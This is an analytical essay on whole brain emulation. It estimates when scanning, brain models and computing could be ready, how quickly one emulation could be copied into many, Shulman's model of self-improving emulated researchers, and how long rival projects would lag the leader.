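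Even very small animals are hard to record. The best recordings of the worm *C. elegans*, which has about 300 neurons, cover half of them for a few minutes while the worm is immobilised, and less than a third when it can crawl. Its head swings so quickly and its body bends into so many shapes that no current software can track the cells. Larval zebrafish have been easier. Researchers from Harvard, the Janelia research campus and Google recorded 70,000 neurons in one larva during behavioural tasks and then scanned the same animal's brain with an electron microscope. They published a benchmark based on the recordings in March 2025 and expected to finish the wiring map in 2026. The project has cost more than $10 million since 2019.

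Modellers therefore cannot count on recording a whole human brain. They will have to learn how a neuron's structure and molecules determine its activity by studying small animals and pieces of tissue, then infer the activity of human neurons from a scan. Schons calls this approach speculative and surprisingly underexplored.

The most encouraging brain model so far is of a fruit fly. In 2024 a group at the University of California, Berkeley, took the fly's wiring map and gave every neuron a simple rule for firing, based on the strength of its inputs and whether each input excites or inhibits it. They fed an artificial sugar signal into the taste neurons and let activity spread through the network. The firing matched recordings from real flies reasonably well, and the model reproduced one act of feeding and one of grooming. But the researchers had silenced most of the virtual brain so that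 it would not interfere, and the model could not simulate flight, courtship or learning.

Schons expects a good emulation of an animal with fewer than a million neurons within three to eight years. A convincing mouse model might follow in the 2030s for about a billion dollars, and a human one by the late 2040s for tens of billions. The human figure assumes that the cost of mapping falls well below $100 billion. Schons allows for costs ten times higher, and for delays of ten years for the mouse and 20 to 50 years for the human. The human estimates are for a generic brain assembled from many people's data. An emulation of one particular person, which is what a template requires, would come later.

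AI may change the order in which computing, scanning and brain models are ready, as well as the dates. It already does much of the tracing of neurons in brain images and can help to write and fit brain models, so the digital parts of the work should speed up most. Fixing, staining and imaging tissue will still take as long as the chemistry and the machines require, which makes it more likely that a physical step, such as scanning, will come last.

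### How many emulations today's computers could run

The computing requirements can be estimated from the second reference case in the 2025 report. It gives each of the 86 billion neurons five electrical compartments and connects the neurons through 170 trillion synapses. The computer updates everything 10,000 times per simulated second. At eight operations per synapse per update, the synapses take 1.4 × 10¹⁹ operations per second, and the neurons add about 2% to that. At 16 bytes per synapse, the model fills 2.7 petabytes of memory (a petabyte is a thousand terabytes). The processors must read all those bytes at every update, which requires a memory bandwidth of 27,000 petabytes per second.

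Memory bandwidth is the tightest constraint. El Capitan performs 1.7 × 10¹⁸ operations per second and has about 44,000 processors, each with 128 gigabytes of fast memory and a bandwidth of 5.3 terabytes per second. It has enough memory to hold two such brains and enough processing power to run one at an eighth of natural speed, but its total bandwidth of about 230 petabytes per second would limit that brain to less than a hundredth of natural speed.

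Much of that reading is unnecessary. A typical neuron fires only around once a second, and between signals the state of a synapse decays in a predictable way. The computer can ignore the synapse until a signal arrives and then calculate in one step how far it has decayed. This takes perhaps 100 operations and 64 bytes of reading and writing per signal. At one signal per second, all the synapses together need 1.7 × 10¹⁶ operations per second, and the neurons now need more than the synapses, at 3 × 10¹⁷. Bandwidth drops to about 11 petabytes per second. The amount of memory needed does not change, so memory is now the limit.

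AI data centres have more memory, bandwidth and processing power. xAI's Colossus began work in 2024 with about 100,000 H100 chips, and the largest data centres have grown several-fold since. A million H100s is a convenient round figure for estimates, and the number of emulations a data centre could run is proportional to its number of chips. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory and a bandwidth of 3.35 terabytes per second. The 10¹⁵ operations per second quoted earlier for this chip come from circuits that multiply large, dense tables of numbers, and these circuits are of little use for simulating the scattered connections of a brain. The chip's ordinary 32-bit circuits perform 6.7 × 10¹³ operations per second.

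The table shows how many human emulations each machine could run at natural speed. The last column assumes twice as much computer memory per synapse, to include the lasting changes that store new memories. The reference case leaves these changes out.

| Hardware | Updating every synapse at every step | Updating synapses only when signals arrive | The same, with room for learning |
|---|---|---|---|
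| El Capitan | 0.009 | 2 | 1 |
| Data centre with a million H100s | 0.12 | 30 | 15 |
| World's AI chips, January 2026 (15 million H100s) | 2 | 440 | 220 |

Schons reaches a similar result by a different method. With the simplest possible neurons, a human simulation would need about 20,000 graphics processors, which implies 50 emulations in the million-chip data centre and 750 on all the AI chips in the world. The roadmap's level 5 estimate is far higher, at 10²² operations per second. All the AI chips in the world together would then run one emulation at a tenth of natural speed.

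All of these counts are upper limits because they ignore the traffic between chips. The Fudan simulation ran so slowly mainly because its processors spent their time waiting for messages from one another. Schons sees moving data, rather than arithmetic, as the main computing problem today. Sandberg's assumption that memory would be ready long before processing also fails here, because memory limits both of the more efficient versions.

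Still, computing is much closer to ready than scanning or brain models. At $30,000 per H100, a billion dollars buys about 33,000 chips, with just enough memory for one emulation and none left for learning. The richest project in Sandberg's model could therefore already afford the hardware for an emulation at this level of detail, and the overshoot is about 0.001. If computing per dollar, including memory, doubles every two years, the overshoot will be about 2 in 2048, near Schons's optimistic date for a human model. A company with $100 billion worth of machines would then have room for about 200,000 emulations. If the model came twenty years later, the overshoot would be about 2,000.

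If an emulation needs the roadmap's 10²² operations per second, the company could run about 45 emulations in 2048 instead of 200,000. If the emulation must also include the chemistry inside cells, which multiplies the processing by another thousand, the company could not run even one at natural speed, and computing might come last. Memory has also been getting cheaper more slowly than arithmetic, so the larger estimates of how many emulations the company could run are probably too high. On present evidence, scanning or brain models seem likely to be the last bottleneck, provided that something close to the 2025 report's level of detail is enough.

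### Does emulation require understanding the brain?

Which technology comes last depends largely on an old disagreement over Hanson's claim that people can port a mind to a computer without knowing how the mind works. In "When Simulations Replace Reality", a *Scientific American* interview, Hanson says this requires a signal-processing model of every kind of brain cell, but no theory of thought. He expects computing, scanning and brain models all to be ready within roughly a century.

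Steven Byrnes, who researches the safety of brain-like AI, disagrees, and argues that nobody will get an emulation to work without first understanding the brain. The practical difficulty is finding mistakes. Even a simple digital neuron has hundreds of adjustable numbers, according to Schons, and a detailed one may have millions. A scan measures some of them imprecisely and misses others. When the assembled brain behaves wrongly, the modellers must work out which numbers are wrong. If they know that a certain circuit tracks which way the animal is facing, they can test and correct it separately, but if they don't know what any circuit does, they can tell only that the whole emulation has failed.

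Small mistakes may also matter a great deal. Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Stephen Larson* records the views of the coordinator of OpenWorm, a volunteer project to simulate *C. elegans*. Larson thinks anything that affects a neuron's voltage may be relevant to what the neuron computes, because the brain is so non-linear that a small difference in one cell can spread to large groups of cells. Larson also warns that models that work for the retina may not work elsewhere, where the cell types and circuits differ.

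Taken literally, Larson's point would rule out brains as well as emulations. Living neurons are noisy, and people go on thinking through fevers, tiredness and minor injuries, which they could not do if their brains depended on every small difference in voltage. Sandberg and Bostrom rely on this robustness when they require only that the model's errors be smaller than the brain's own noise. But much of that noise cancels out because it pushes different cells in different directions, while an error in the model of one cell type pushes every cell of that type the same way, much as a drug does. Modest doses of some drugs change a person's mood, memory or judgement. An emulation with such an error might talk sensibly and still be useless at the original's job.

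The worm *C. elegans* is the usual evidence against Hanson's view. Its wiring map has existed since 1986, and a single computer chip of that decade could have run 2,000 simple neurons, so neither scanning nor computing delayed its emulation. *Whole Brain Emulation: No Progress on C. elegans After 10 Years*, a LessWrong post, reports that David Dalrymple, who ran one attempt to simulate the worm's nervous system, gave a 76% chance of a complete working simulation by June 2014 and 99.8% by January 2020. Neither that project nor OpenWorm met either date, and Larson described OpenWorm in 2015 as only 20 to 30 percent of the way there.

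The wiring map also turned out to be a poor guide to activity. In 2023 Francesco Randi, Andrew Leifer and colleagues at Princeton used light to activate individual worm neurons while they watched the others, and measured 10,438 pairs. The responses differed from what the anatomy predicted, partly because neurons also release chemicals that act on cells they have no synapse with. A model that left out these chemicals would be wrong no matter how accurately its wiring had been measured.

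Schons instead attributes the slow progress on the worm to recordings that are too poor to fit models to. Hanson's approach also needs this data about components, so work on the worm cannot settle the argument. The Berkeley fly somewhat supports Hanson's view, since very simple neurons and an accurate map were enough to predict part of a behaviour that nobody had programmed in. A better test would be to fit a model to a zebrafish's activity during some tasks and see whether it predicts the same fish's behaviour in others. If it does and nobody can explain why, Hanson's view will look much stronger.

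Learning is the hardest part for either side. To find the rules by which synapses change over days and weeks, researchers would like to follow the same synapses in a living brain at very fine resolution, but the methods with that resolution destroy the tissue, so they can image it only once. The rules also depend on hormones, sleep and the production of new proteins, which a wiring map does not record. A model with the wrong rules could pass a short test and then behave less and less like the original brain over a few weeks of work.

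If Hanson is right, laboratories can complete the brain models one cell type at a time, and others can follow their progress. The slow work of imaging a human brain would then probably come last, and there would be a fair amount of warning and very few templates. If Byrnes is right, brain models are more likely to come last, and the decisive advance could be sudden. Modellers would also learn from that advance which details they can leave out, so each emulation would need less computing and the overhang would be even larger.

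## How fast one emulation could become many

Once a project has one working emulation, it can make a second by loading the saved state onto idle processors. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, an online cost estimate from 2026, puts the state that must stay in memory at 3 to 5 petabytes. Inside a data centre, each chip needs only the part of the brain it will simulate. For an H100 that is at most 80 gigabytes, which takes about two seconds to transfer over a typical 400-gigabit-per-second link. Sending 4 petabytes to another city at a terabit per second takes about nine hours. Each copy can also be copied, so ten rounds of doubling turn one emulation into 1,024.

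At that pace, copying time hardly matters. The number of emulations depends on how much hardware the project can get and on whether the copies have work worth doing.

### Finding hardware

The 2026 estimate is that each emulation would need 10,000 to 40,000 H100s, with 20,000 as the central figure. Twenty thousand chips have only 1.6 petabytes of fast memory, so the central figure presumably depends on compressing the emulation's state. Renting that many chips at $2 each per hour would cost $40,000 an hour. Even if the emulation ran at five times human speed, it would cost $8,000 to do an hour's worth of human work, compared with perhaps $200 for a senior human specialist. If the price of computing halves every two years, the two costs would be equal in about 11 years.

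Somebody has to subsidise every copy until an emulation earns more than it costs, after which a project can expand out of its earnings. In *Emulations Go Foom*, Hanson (2008) imagined a project that begins to sell emulation labour as soon as an emulation costs much less than the wages of some profession. He expected sales to start slowly because regulators would have to approve the product and employers would have to reorganise their work around it, which could take months or years.

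Shulman replied the same day with *Brain Emulation and Hard Takeoff*, which lists faster ways to get computers. A government could assign the project a large share of the country's server farms. A private firm could have its emulations write music, games and books, and sell these online without revealing who made them. The emulations would stay on the firm's own machines, where customers could not copy them. The firm could also approach a few dozen billionaires and chief executives in secret, and prove what it had by producing a complex original text moments after they asked for one. Stealing computing time is another possibility. The demonstration would no longer impress anyone, because any chatbot can now write a complex text on request, and the emulations' books and music would now compete with very cheap AI-generated ones.

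Hanson suggested in 1994 that a copy might borrow the money for its own hardware, rather than earn it first, and repay the loan from its wages. In the 2008 discussion, Shulman warned that lenders would need to trust the courts to enforce repayment, and that a firm seeking very large loans would attract governments' attention and they might seize the technology.

An emulation project has to compete with the computers' current users, however it pays for the hardware. By the 2026 estimate, the chips that run one emulation could instead serve 1,250 to 2,500 simultaneous copies of a leading AI model. A project might rent 1% of the world's chips at close to the going rate, but trying to rent half of them would push the rate up sharply. The hardware overhang that a project can afford to use may therefore be much smaller than the stock of chips suggests.

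### Training one worker and copying the result

A project needs to train only one emulation for each job. Say it takes five subjective years to learn a speciality, and 1,000 copies of the trained emulation then work for ten subjective years each. The training adds 0.05% to the computing the work requires, whereas training 1,000 people separately would add 50% to their working time. Hanson compared this to software, where the first copy is expensive and the rest cost very little, so the seller charges well above the cost of a copy to recover the investment.

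Firms could improve training by trial and error. Shulman imagined teaching thousands of copies of the same emulation by different methods, testing them all, and using the best performer as the template for the next round. A firm could also avoid spending time on sleep and leisure by running copies that start rested and end after a day's work, though it would lose whatever they learned that day. Hanson estimates in *The Age of Em* that this would cut costs by a factor of two or three.

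Some skills would be harder to teach this way. A fast emulation could get through the textbooks quickly, but, as Hanson pointed out in 1994, people learn most jobs mainly by watching and working with colleagues, and at first nearly all of those colleagues would be humans working at ordinary speed. The template would also age. Hanson guesses that after a few subjective centuries a mind becomes too inflexible to compete, and the firm then has to train a younger saved state again.

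A thousand copies of one good physicist are also worth less than a thousand different good physicists, at least for open-ended research, because the copies start with the same ideas and blind spots. Hanson thought this would be a drawback in creative trades but might be an advantage in contract law, where clients value a standard product with a reputation. In *Shulman On Superorgs*, a blog post criticising Shulman's 2010 paper, Hanson adds that copies can't easily pool what they learn. If one copy spends a year on chip design and another on neuroscience, nobody knows how to merge them into one mind with both skills. A firm that always makes its copies from one central template must either discard the specialised learning or accept a generalist who is worse at each task than a specialist. Hanson therefore expects training to have some efficient scale, with a group of identical copies for each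 range of tasks.

### Dividing the hardware between copies and speed

A project with enough processing power to run 1,000 emulations at human speed can instead run fewer of them faster. The total amount of work stays the same, but the choice affects how soon a particular job is finished.

Suppose a job requires 20 subjective years of work that must be done in order, followed by 2,000 subjective years of work that any number of copies can share. It also requires six months of laboratory experiments, which nobody can speed up. The last column assumes 4 petabytes per copy.

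| Copies | Speed-up | Ordered work | Shared work | Experiments | Total time | Memory (petabytes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 20 years | 2 years | 6 months | 22.5 years | 4,000 |
| 100 | 10 | 2 years | 2 years | 6 months | 4.5 years | 400 |
| 10 | 100 | 10 weeks | 2 years | 6 months | 2.7 years | 40 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 1 week | 2 years | 6 months | 2.5 years | 4 |

Going from human speed to ten times human speed saves 18 years. Going from 100 to 1,000 times saves about two months, because most of the remaining time is the two years of shared work and six months of experiments, which extra speed doesn't shorten. A project can also change partway through how it divides its computing power between speed and copies. Shulman imagined an emulation that studies at very high speed and then splits into many copies to apply what it has learned.

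Another of Hanson's posts, *Fast Em Bosses*, gives further reasons to prefer speed. Fast workers are useful in a race against a rival and in work that needs close coordination. For example, one very fast emulation could write a whole software system that would otherwise require a large team and many meetings. However, a single worker has to switch between tasks and is unlikely to be the best person for all of them.

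*Scales*, a chapter of *The Age of Em*, estimates how fast an emulation could run by comparing brains with electronic circuits. Nerve fibres carry signals at 0.5 to 120 metres per second. Signals in circuit boards travel at about half the speed of light, between one million and 300 million times faster than in nerve fibres. A neuron takes at least 20 milliseconds to react, while the fastest circuits switch in about 1.5 trillionths of a second. If a program can compute one firing of a neuron in 10,000 such switching times, the emulation runs about a million times faster than a brain. This is the basis of Hanson's estimate that cost rises in proportion to speed only up to about a million times the speed of a brain. That limit would be lower if energy and cooling were expensive.

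That calculation assumes machines with enough parallel circuits to work on the whole brain at once. On existing chips, the maximum speed is far lower. According to the 2026 estimate, the computer must update every neuron once per 0.1 milliseconds of brain time, and all the chips must exchange signals before the next step begins. At human speed, each step can take 100 microseconds. With 20,000 chips, each chip simulates 4.3 million neurons and needs about 11 microseconds for the arithmetic. At five times human speed, a step lasts 20 microseconds, which leaves about 9 for communication. At ten times human speed, a step lasts 10 microseconds, which is too short for the arithmetic alone. More chips would shorten the arithmetic, but at 100 times human speed each step lasts one microsecond, about as long as a message takes to cross the network and return.

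Adding chips also creates more traffic between them. Suppose each chip simulates a small cube of brain tissue. If the project cuts every cube into eight, each chip has an eighth of the arithmetic to do, but the total surface across which chips exchange signals doubles. Long nerve fibres between distant regions add further traffic. *Real-Time Cortical Simulation on Neuromorphic Hardware* (2019) likewise reports that communication is the main computational burden in such simulations and grows disproportionately with network size.

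The standard test for brain-simulation hardware is a model of a small piece of cortex with about 77,000 neurons. SpiNNaker, a computer designed for simulating neurons, first ran it at a twentieth of natural speed, then in 2019 ran it at natural speed for 12 hours. According to *Fast and Flexible Spiking Network Simulations on Massively Distributed On-Chip Memory Accelerators* (2026), a machine called neuroAIx, which uses reprogrammable chips and its own message-routing hardware, has run the same model at 20 times natural speed. A human brain has about a million times as many neurons. *Digital Twin Brain* (2023) reports that simulating 1.86 billion neurons, about 2% of the human number, took 82,944 nodes of Japan's K computer 41 minutes for each second of brain activity.

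An overhang of general-purpose chips would therefore make it much easier for its owner to run many copies than to run very fast ones. If emulations can run at no more than five times human speed, the example job takes 6.5 years, including four years for the work that must be done in sequence. Million-fold speed-ups would need new machines that manufacturers have not yet designed.

Memory further weakens the trade-off between copies and speed. If an emulation needs 20,000 chips just to hold its state, their processors are partly idle at human speed. The owner can run it five times faster on the same chips, and slowing it down would not make room for another copy. Hanson expected the reverse in 2015. According to AI Impacts, his middle estimate was that an emulation could slow to a ten-billionth of human speed before memory became its main cost. His figures drew on the prices of hard disks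 as well as memory. A very slow emulation might well be stored on disk, but one running at human speed needs its synapses in fast memory, which costs far more per byte.

Energy matters more for later growth than for the first copies. At 700 watts per chip, 20,000 H100s draw 14 megawatts before cooling, compared with about 20 watts for a human brain. The electricity would cost perhaps $1,000 an hour, compared with $40,000 an hour to rent the chips. A thousand emulations would need 14 gigawatts, roughly the output of 14 large nuclear reactors. Existing data centres already have power for their chips, so a project that takes over running machines also gets their power supply. New machines would need new power stations or a large improvement in efficiency.

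### Wages, copying and the speed of factories

In 1994 Hanson asked how many copies people would want to make. In his example, somebody offers to pay for a copy of an emulated contract lawyer who has no particular wish for company. She might agree if the copy would find its life worth living. The copy can support itself if a lawyer's wages cover its hardware rent and whatever else it considers essential. If wages are well above that level, the copy can even start in debt for its hardware and still come out ahead.

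The same reasoning applies to each further copy, which adds to the supply of contract lawyers and pushes their wages down. Copying stops when wages reach the lowest income that any capable emulation will accept. Most emulations might refuse to live on so little, but copies of the few willing ones could supply the whole market. Hanson concluded that a large share of all contract lawyers would be copies of a single person. Jobs that need a body would be affected later, so programmers would face competition from emulations before janitors did.

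Shulman later added that copying would raise hardware rents, because people would keep renting hardware to make more copies as long as wages exceeded the cost of running an emulation. If lawyers earn $100 an hour at first and the hardware to run one costs $10 an hour, copying might continue until both the wage and the rent are $20. After that, the number of emulations can grow only if someone builds more hardware or finds a way to run an emulation on less of it. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson expects almost all wages to fall to within about four times the cost of hardware and utilities once a thousand humans have been scanned to compete for jobs.

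Growth at the speed of factories could still be very fast. In a standard economic model, output is K^a × L^(1−a), where K is capital, L is labour and a is about 0.3. If factories double the stock of machines but the number of workers stays the same, output rises by only 23%. People take decades to raise, so a shortage of workers eventually makes extra machines less useful. Emulations remove that limit, because a factory that builds computers in effect builds workers too. When both double, so does output. Hanson estimates that the economy would then double every few weeks. He bases this on how long today's factories take to produce their own mass in goods and on the historical trend in growth rates. He thinks the speed of the emulations themselves would add little to growth.

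This estimate may understate how long it takes to make chips. A modern chip plant takes two years or more to build and relies on machines from a handful of suppliers. If computers remain that hard to make, the supply of emulations could at first double every year or two rather than every few weeks.

With a hardware overhang, the number of emulations can at first grow faster than factories can build hardware for them. Suppose the owner of the first emulation already has enough hardware to run 1,000. The population can then grow from one to 1,000 in the days or weeks it takes to free the machines from other work and load the copies. The next thousandfold increase takes ten years if the stock of suitable hardware doubles every year, or seven months if it doubles every three weeks.

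Hanson argued in 1994 that cheap hardware would favour the first people to be emulated. If the earliest emulations could run fast and cheaply, they would gain experience and a reputation before others arrived, and billions of copies of a few dozen people might fill nearly every job. Delaying emulation for political reasons would make this worse, since computers would keep improving in the meantime.

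Finding work for copies of an emulation would take longer than making them. Hanson expected the population of emulations to grow only as fast as people could arrange loans, build hardware, learn new jobs and find employers. The labour market might absorb a thousand extra lawyers in a week, but not a hundred million.

AI now presents a larger problem for the argument, which assumes that human skills will still be scarce and well paid when emulations arrive. According to the 2026 estimate, human-level AI will probably come first. By the same estimate, a 2,000-word memo costs a few cents from a current AI model, while an emulation would need several hours at $40,000, about a million times the cost. If AI has already pushed the price of most mental work below the cost of running an emulation, nobody will have a commercial reason to make the second copy unless some jobs specifically require a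 human mind or emulation becomes enormously cheaper.

### Shulman's feedback model

Copies can also work on the software that runs them. A thousand emulated engineers might find a way to run emulations on half the hardware, which makes room for a thousand more. Shulman described this with three quantities. The stock of knowledge, s, is the number of researcher-years that people and emulations have spent on improving emulation design. The hardware base, h, is the amount of computing the project has. The efficiency, e, is the number of emulated researchers that one unit of hardware can run, and it rises as s rises. Knowledge then grows at the rate

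ds/dt = h × e(s)

A project with 50 units of hardware and 20 researchers on each, for example, adds 1,000 researcher-years to its knowledge every year. Shulman treated h as fixed in the short run.

The outcome depends on how quickly research pays off in efficiency. Suppose e is proportional to s^p, so that doubling the accumulated research multiplies efficiency by 2^p. Let s₀ and e₀ be the starting values, and let τ = s₀ / (h × e₀), which is the time the project would need to double its knowledge if it kept working at its starting pace. The equation has three solutions:

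- If p is less than 1, s = s₀ × [1 + (1 − p)t/τ]^(1/(1 − p)). Knowledge keeps growing, but each doubling takes longer than the last.
- If p equals 1, s = s₀ × exp(t/τ). Knowledge doubles at regular intervals of 0.69τ.
- If p is greater than 1, s = s₀ × [1 − (p − 1)t/τ]^(−1/(p − 1)). Each doubling takes less time than the last, and the formula reaches infinity at t = τ/(p − 1).

Real efficiency can't become infinite, because every emulation needs some hardware. The last formula describes growth only up to whatever limit physics and the brain impose.

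Suppose the first emulation took 10,000 researcher-years to develop. A project with hardware for 1,000 emulated researchers then has a τ of ten years. If an overhang lets the project run 100,000 emulated researchers, τ is about five weeks. The table gives the time to reach a tenfold or thousandfold improvement in efficiency.

| p | Tenfold gain, starting with 1,000 researchers | Tenfold gain, starting with 100,000 | Thousandfold gain, starting with 100,000 |
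|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 180 years | 22 months | 200 years |
| 1 | 23 years | 12 weeks | 8 months |
| 2 | 7 years | 25 days | 5 weeks |

Shulman also said that steady doubling requires a very specific function e(s), which differs for each value of h. He expected self-improvement to become very slow with less hardware and to explode immediately with ten times as much. This is only partly correct. If e is proportional to s, doubling is steady for any value of h, and h only sets the rate. Ten times the hardware shortens a doubling time of one year to about five weeks. Shulman's remark is correct if it refers to a particular doubling time, since keeping that time the same with more hardware would require lower values of e(s).

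The amount of hardware, h, doesn't change the shape of the curve. Whatever function e(s) is, a project with ten times the hardware goes through the same sequence of improvements in a tenth of the time. An overhang can therefore turn decades of slow progress into months, which may well look like an explosion from outside. But if p is below 1, growth still slows relative to its starting pace.

If hardware grows over time, steady growth in the number of emulations over years, rather than weeks, does not require p to be 1. For example, if p is 0.5 and factories keep doubling the hardware h at regular intervals, efficiency e eventually doubles each time h does. The number of emulations, h × e, then quadruples each time the hardware doubles.

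The equation also treats 100,000 researchers working for a month as equal to 1,000 working for 100 months. This is inconsistent with Shulman and Sandberg's own argument for a large overhang, which involves a serial bottleneck, meaning steps that must be done in order. If progress instead rises only with the square root of the number of researchers, a hundredfold increase in hardware speeds up research tenfold, and steady doubling requires p to be 2 rather than 1. Faster emulations would help with the steps that must be done in order, but not much on hardware that allows only a fivefold speed-up.

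Some of the work also needs calendar time. Emulated engineers can test a new version of the software on an emulation, which at five times human speed produces a month of behaviour in six days. But if they need new measurements of living neurons, the 2026 estimate allows one to three months for each batch of cultured cells to mature before experiments can begin.

Nobody has measured p. Shulman argued that thousands of human researchers must already be making substantial progress by the time emulations become cheap enough to replace them, so a workforce hundreds of times larger should achieve a great deal even with diminishing returns. This argument is reasonable for the first few improvements, but it does not establish that later ones keep coming at the same rate, and efficiency gains usually get harder as engineers use up the easy ones. Thorstad (2024) similarly argues in *Against the singularity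 hypothesis* that arguments for runaway self-improvement in AI rest on growth assumptions with too little support.

Hanson also objected on economic grounds that a project does not get cheap research by using its own emulations. If an emulation costs $20 an hour to run and customers would pay $100, every hour it spends on research costs the project $100 in lost income, the same price an outsider would pay. Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of advanced AI, replied that the leading project gets its emulations "wholesale instead of retail". Hanson's accounting is correct if the project can sell as much labour as it likes at $100 an hour. It is less convincing in the early months, when customers are wary and the owner wants to keep the technology secret, because the emulations might then have nothing more profitable to do than research.

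### How much more efficient could emulations become?

Hanson believed that efficiency had plenty of room to rise, without which the model would matter little. In his 2008 account, the first project spends whatever computing it can afford on making the emulation faithful enough to hold a conversation. Its engineers then try many shortcuts, checking after each one that the emulation is still sane. Hanson expected efficiency gains of several factors of ten to come easily and further gains to be much harder. He thought most of the improvement would come from many small changes rather than a few great insights.

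Yudkowsky found this implausible. He wrote that claiming people could make an emulation a thousand times more efficient without understanding the brain went much further than claiming they could build one without understanding it. Anyone who could remove 99.9% of the computation and leave the person intact would know enough about the mind to improve it. The result would be enhanced minds, and possibly AI written from scratch, rather than a large population of ordinary people running on computers.

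Hanson replied that he was measuring gains relative to a first emulation that would probably be far more detailed than necessary, as Sandberg and Bostrom also expect in their roadmap. Removing detail that has no effect requires much less understanding than redesigning the parts that do the thinking.

Recent work on simulation partly supports Hanson. According to the 2026 estimate, updating synapses only when signals arrive would make the whole simulation 10 to 50 times faster in practice, and storing numbers at lower precision would save another factor of two. Neither step requires knowing what the brain's circuits do.

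But programmers already know these tricks, so they will presumably build them into the first emulation. The tricks reduce the computing it needs, which enlarges the overhang when it arrives, but they are not available as later improvements. The gains that matter in Shulman's model are those that people can find only by experimenting on a working emulation.

The computing power required might fall much further. The post cites a 2020 estimate by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith that about 10¹⁵ operations per second might be enough for the brain's mental work, which is 300 to 1,000 times less than the least demanding simulation the post considers. Engineers could approach that figure by training an artificial neural network to imitate all or part of the emulation, a technique known as distillation. Neither side of the 2008 argument discussed this route. Distillation needs little understanding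 of the brain, as Hanson would want, but it replaces the brain's internal workings with different ones, so by Sandberg and Bostrom's definition the product might be a simulation of the person rather than an emulation.

A distilled shortcut would also be hard to check. The post suggests that engineers could probably distil the next few seconds of a person's behaviour at moderate cost, but capturing how someone's memories and beliefs change over several years might require running the original emulation for years of subjective time to produce training data. Quick tests would miss a shortcut that slowly distorts learning, and a project that relied on them might make a thousand copies with the same fault.

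Not every gain in efficiency makes room for more copies, because memory is a tighter limit than processing power, as Zanichelli and colleagues also conclude. If programmers reduce the arithmetic tenfold but every synapse still takes the same number of bytes, the owner can't fit in another emulation. The existing copies might run somewhat faster, up to the limit set by communication between chips. To run more copies on the same machines, programmers would have to store each synapse in fewer bytes or find synapses the emulation can do without.

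## How long rivals would need to copy the scanning hardware

The first project to run an emulation has the technology to itself until a rival runs one too. The length of this imitation lag may depend on what the leader has that others lack. Ideas and software leak quickly, because engineers change jobs, scientists publish and spies copy files. A new kind of scanning machine is harder to copy. A rival has to understand how it works, obtain or make the parts, assemble them, and keep the machine running for months or years without spoiling a brain. A project whose advantage lies in its scanner might therefore stay ahead longer than one with a better theory or program.

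This reverse-engineering argument is an answer to a question Hanson raised in the 2008 debate with Yudkowsky and Shulman. Hanson thought that very large leads arise only where innovations cannot spread. Chimpanzees could not acquire early humans' brain improvements, because useful genes rarely cross between species. Farmers and industrialists could imitate one another, and their leads were far smaller. Anyone who expects one project to pull far ahead must therefore explain what would stop others from copying it.

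A scanner that is hard to build might delay rivals, but Hanson gave such barriers little weight. Hanson reasoned that if there were many different ways to make an emulation, rivals might have to retool before they could copy the one that worked. But Hanson could not imagine many different ways, and so doubted that the leader could be "much more than a year ahead".

Eckersley and Sandberg (2014), in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, also conclude that much depends on the order in which the research happens. The reasons given in their abstract are the speed of processors and the number of people scanned by the time emulation works, rather than the difficulty of copying the scanning hardware.

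### What rivals would be missing

If computing comes last, the rivals already have scanners and brain models and are waiting for the same fall in prices. The project with the most money goes first. If the computing that a dollar buys doubles every T years, a poorer rival can afford its own emulation after a lag of

L = T × log₂(B₁ / B₂)

where B₁ is the leader's budget and B₂ the rival's. With a doubling every two years, a rival with half the leader's money is two years behind, and one with a tenth is nearly seven years behind. The real gap would probably be shorter, because a working emulation would loosen investors' purses. As Miller pointed out in the 2008 debate, a firm that lags behind can still raise all the money it wants if lenders expect it to make a profit in the end. The lag also matters less in this case, since the leader has hardware for little more than one emulation.

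If brain models are the last part of the technology to be developed, rivals will lack a piece of knowledge, such as the rule by which some type of synapse changes during sleep. One employee who changes jobs can take that knowledge to a rival. Rivals that already have their own scans and computers could then catch up within weeks, unless their scans left out data needed to apply the rule.

Replying to Hanson, Shulman argued that organisations commonly keep technical secrets for at least a few months, and that armed forces keep them much longer when the people involved believe in the cause. Shulman said the Manhattan Project had trouble keeping its secrets from the Soviet Union because many nuclear scientists supported Communism, but kept them better from Nazi Germany. An emulation project might keep secrets better than any human organisation, because after its first success it could replace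 many of its staff with copies of one trusted person, and those copies would have no opportunity to take jobs elsewhere.

If scanning is the last technology to arrive, even a rival with complete blueprints has to build the machines and then use them, and the scanning alone could take years. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* estimates that an optimised set-up would need roughly 16,000 microscope-years to image one human brain by expansion microscopy. A rival could finish in a year with 16,000 microscopes, at a cost of about $4 billion, or in four years with 4,000. Computing will also have improved during the wait for scanners, so a long lag between the leader and its rivals can coincide with a large hardware overhang.

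However, the leader needs a hall full of microscopes too, and rivals may notice it. If they do, they can start building their own long before the first emulation runs. The imitation lag counts only the time after the leader's success, so a rival that began a year later and works at the same pace is one year behind, even if the whole job takes five years. The reverse-engineering argument is therefore strongest for a few very fast machines of an unfamiliar kind, which a project could hide in an ordinary building, and much weaker for a factory of ordinary microscopes.

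### What a lag is worth

If the leader's population of emulations doubles every d years, it grows by a factor of 2^(L/d) during a lag of L years. The table gives this factor for three doubling times.

| Doubling time | 1-year lag | 2-year lag | 4-year lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 1.4 | 2 | 4 |
| 1 year | 2 | 4 | 16 |
| 1 month | 4,096 | 17 million | 280 trillion |

Only the ratio of the lag L to the doubling time d matters, so doubling L has the same effect as halving d. But estimates of d vary far more than estimates of L. Hanson's one-year lag and the four years between the American and Soviet atomic bombs differ by a factor of four, while doubling times of a month and two years differ by a factor of 24.

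The monthly figure is extrapolated from economic history. According to Angle Journal's *Brain emulation economies* (2015), the world economy grew at a steady pace during the foraging era, then over a hundred times faster after the change to farming, and over a hundred times faster again after industrialization. Another jump of that size would make the economy double every month or faster, though two earlier jumps are weak evidence for the size of a third.

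Hardware limits would stop such growth long before the factor reached 17 million. At 20,000 H100s per emulation, 17 million emulations would need about 340 billion chips, more than 20,000 times the world's stock in January 2026. At 700 watts each, the chips would draw about twelve times as much power as humanity now uses in all forms. A leader could reach that population within two years only if emulations became vastly more efficient or emulation arrived after decades of further progress in computing.

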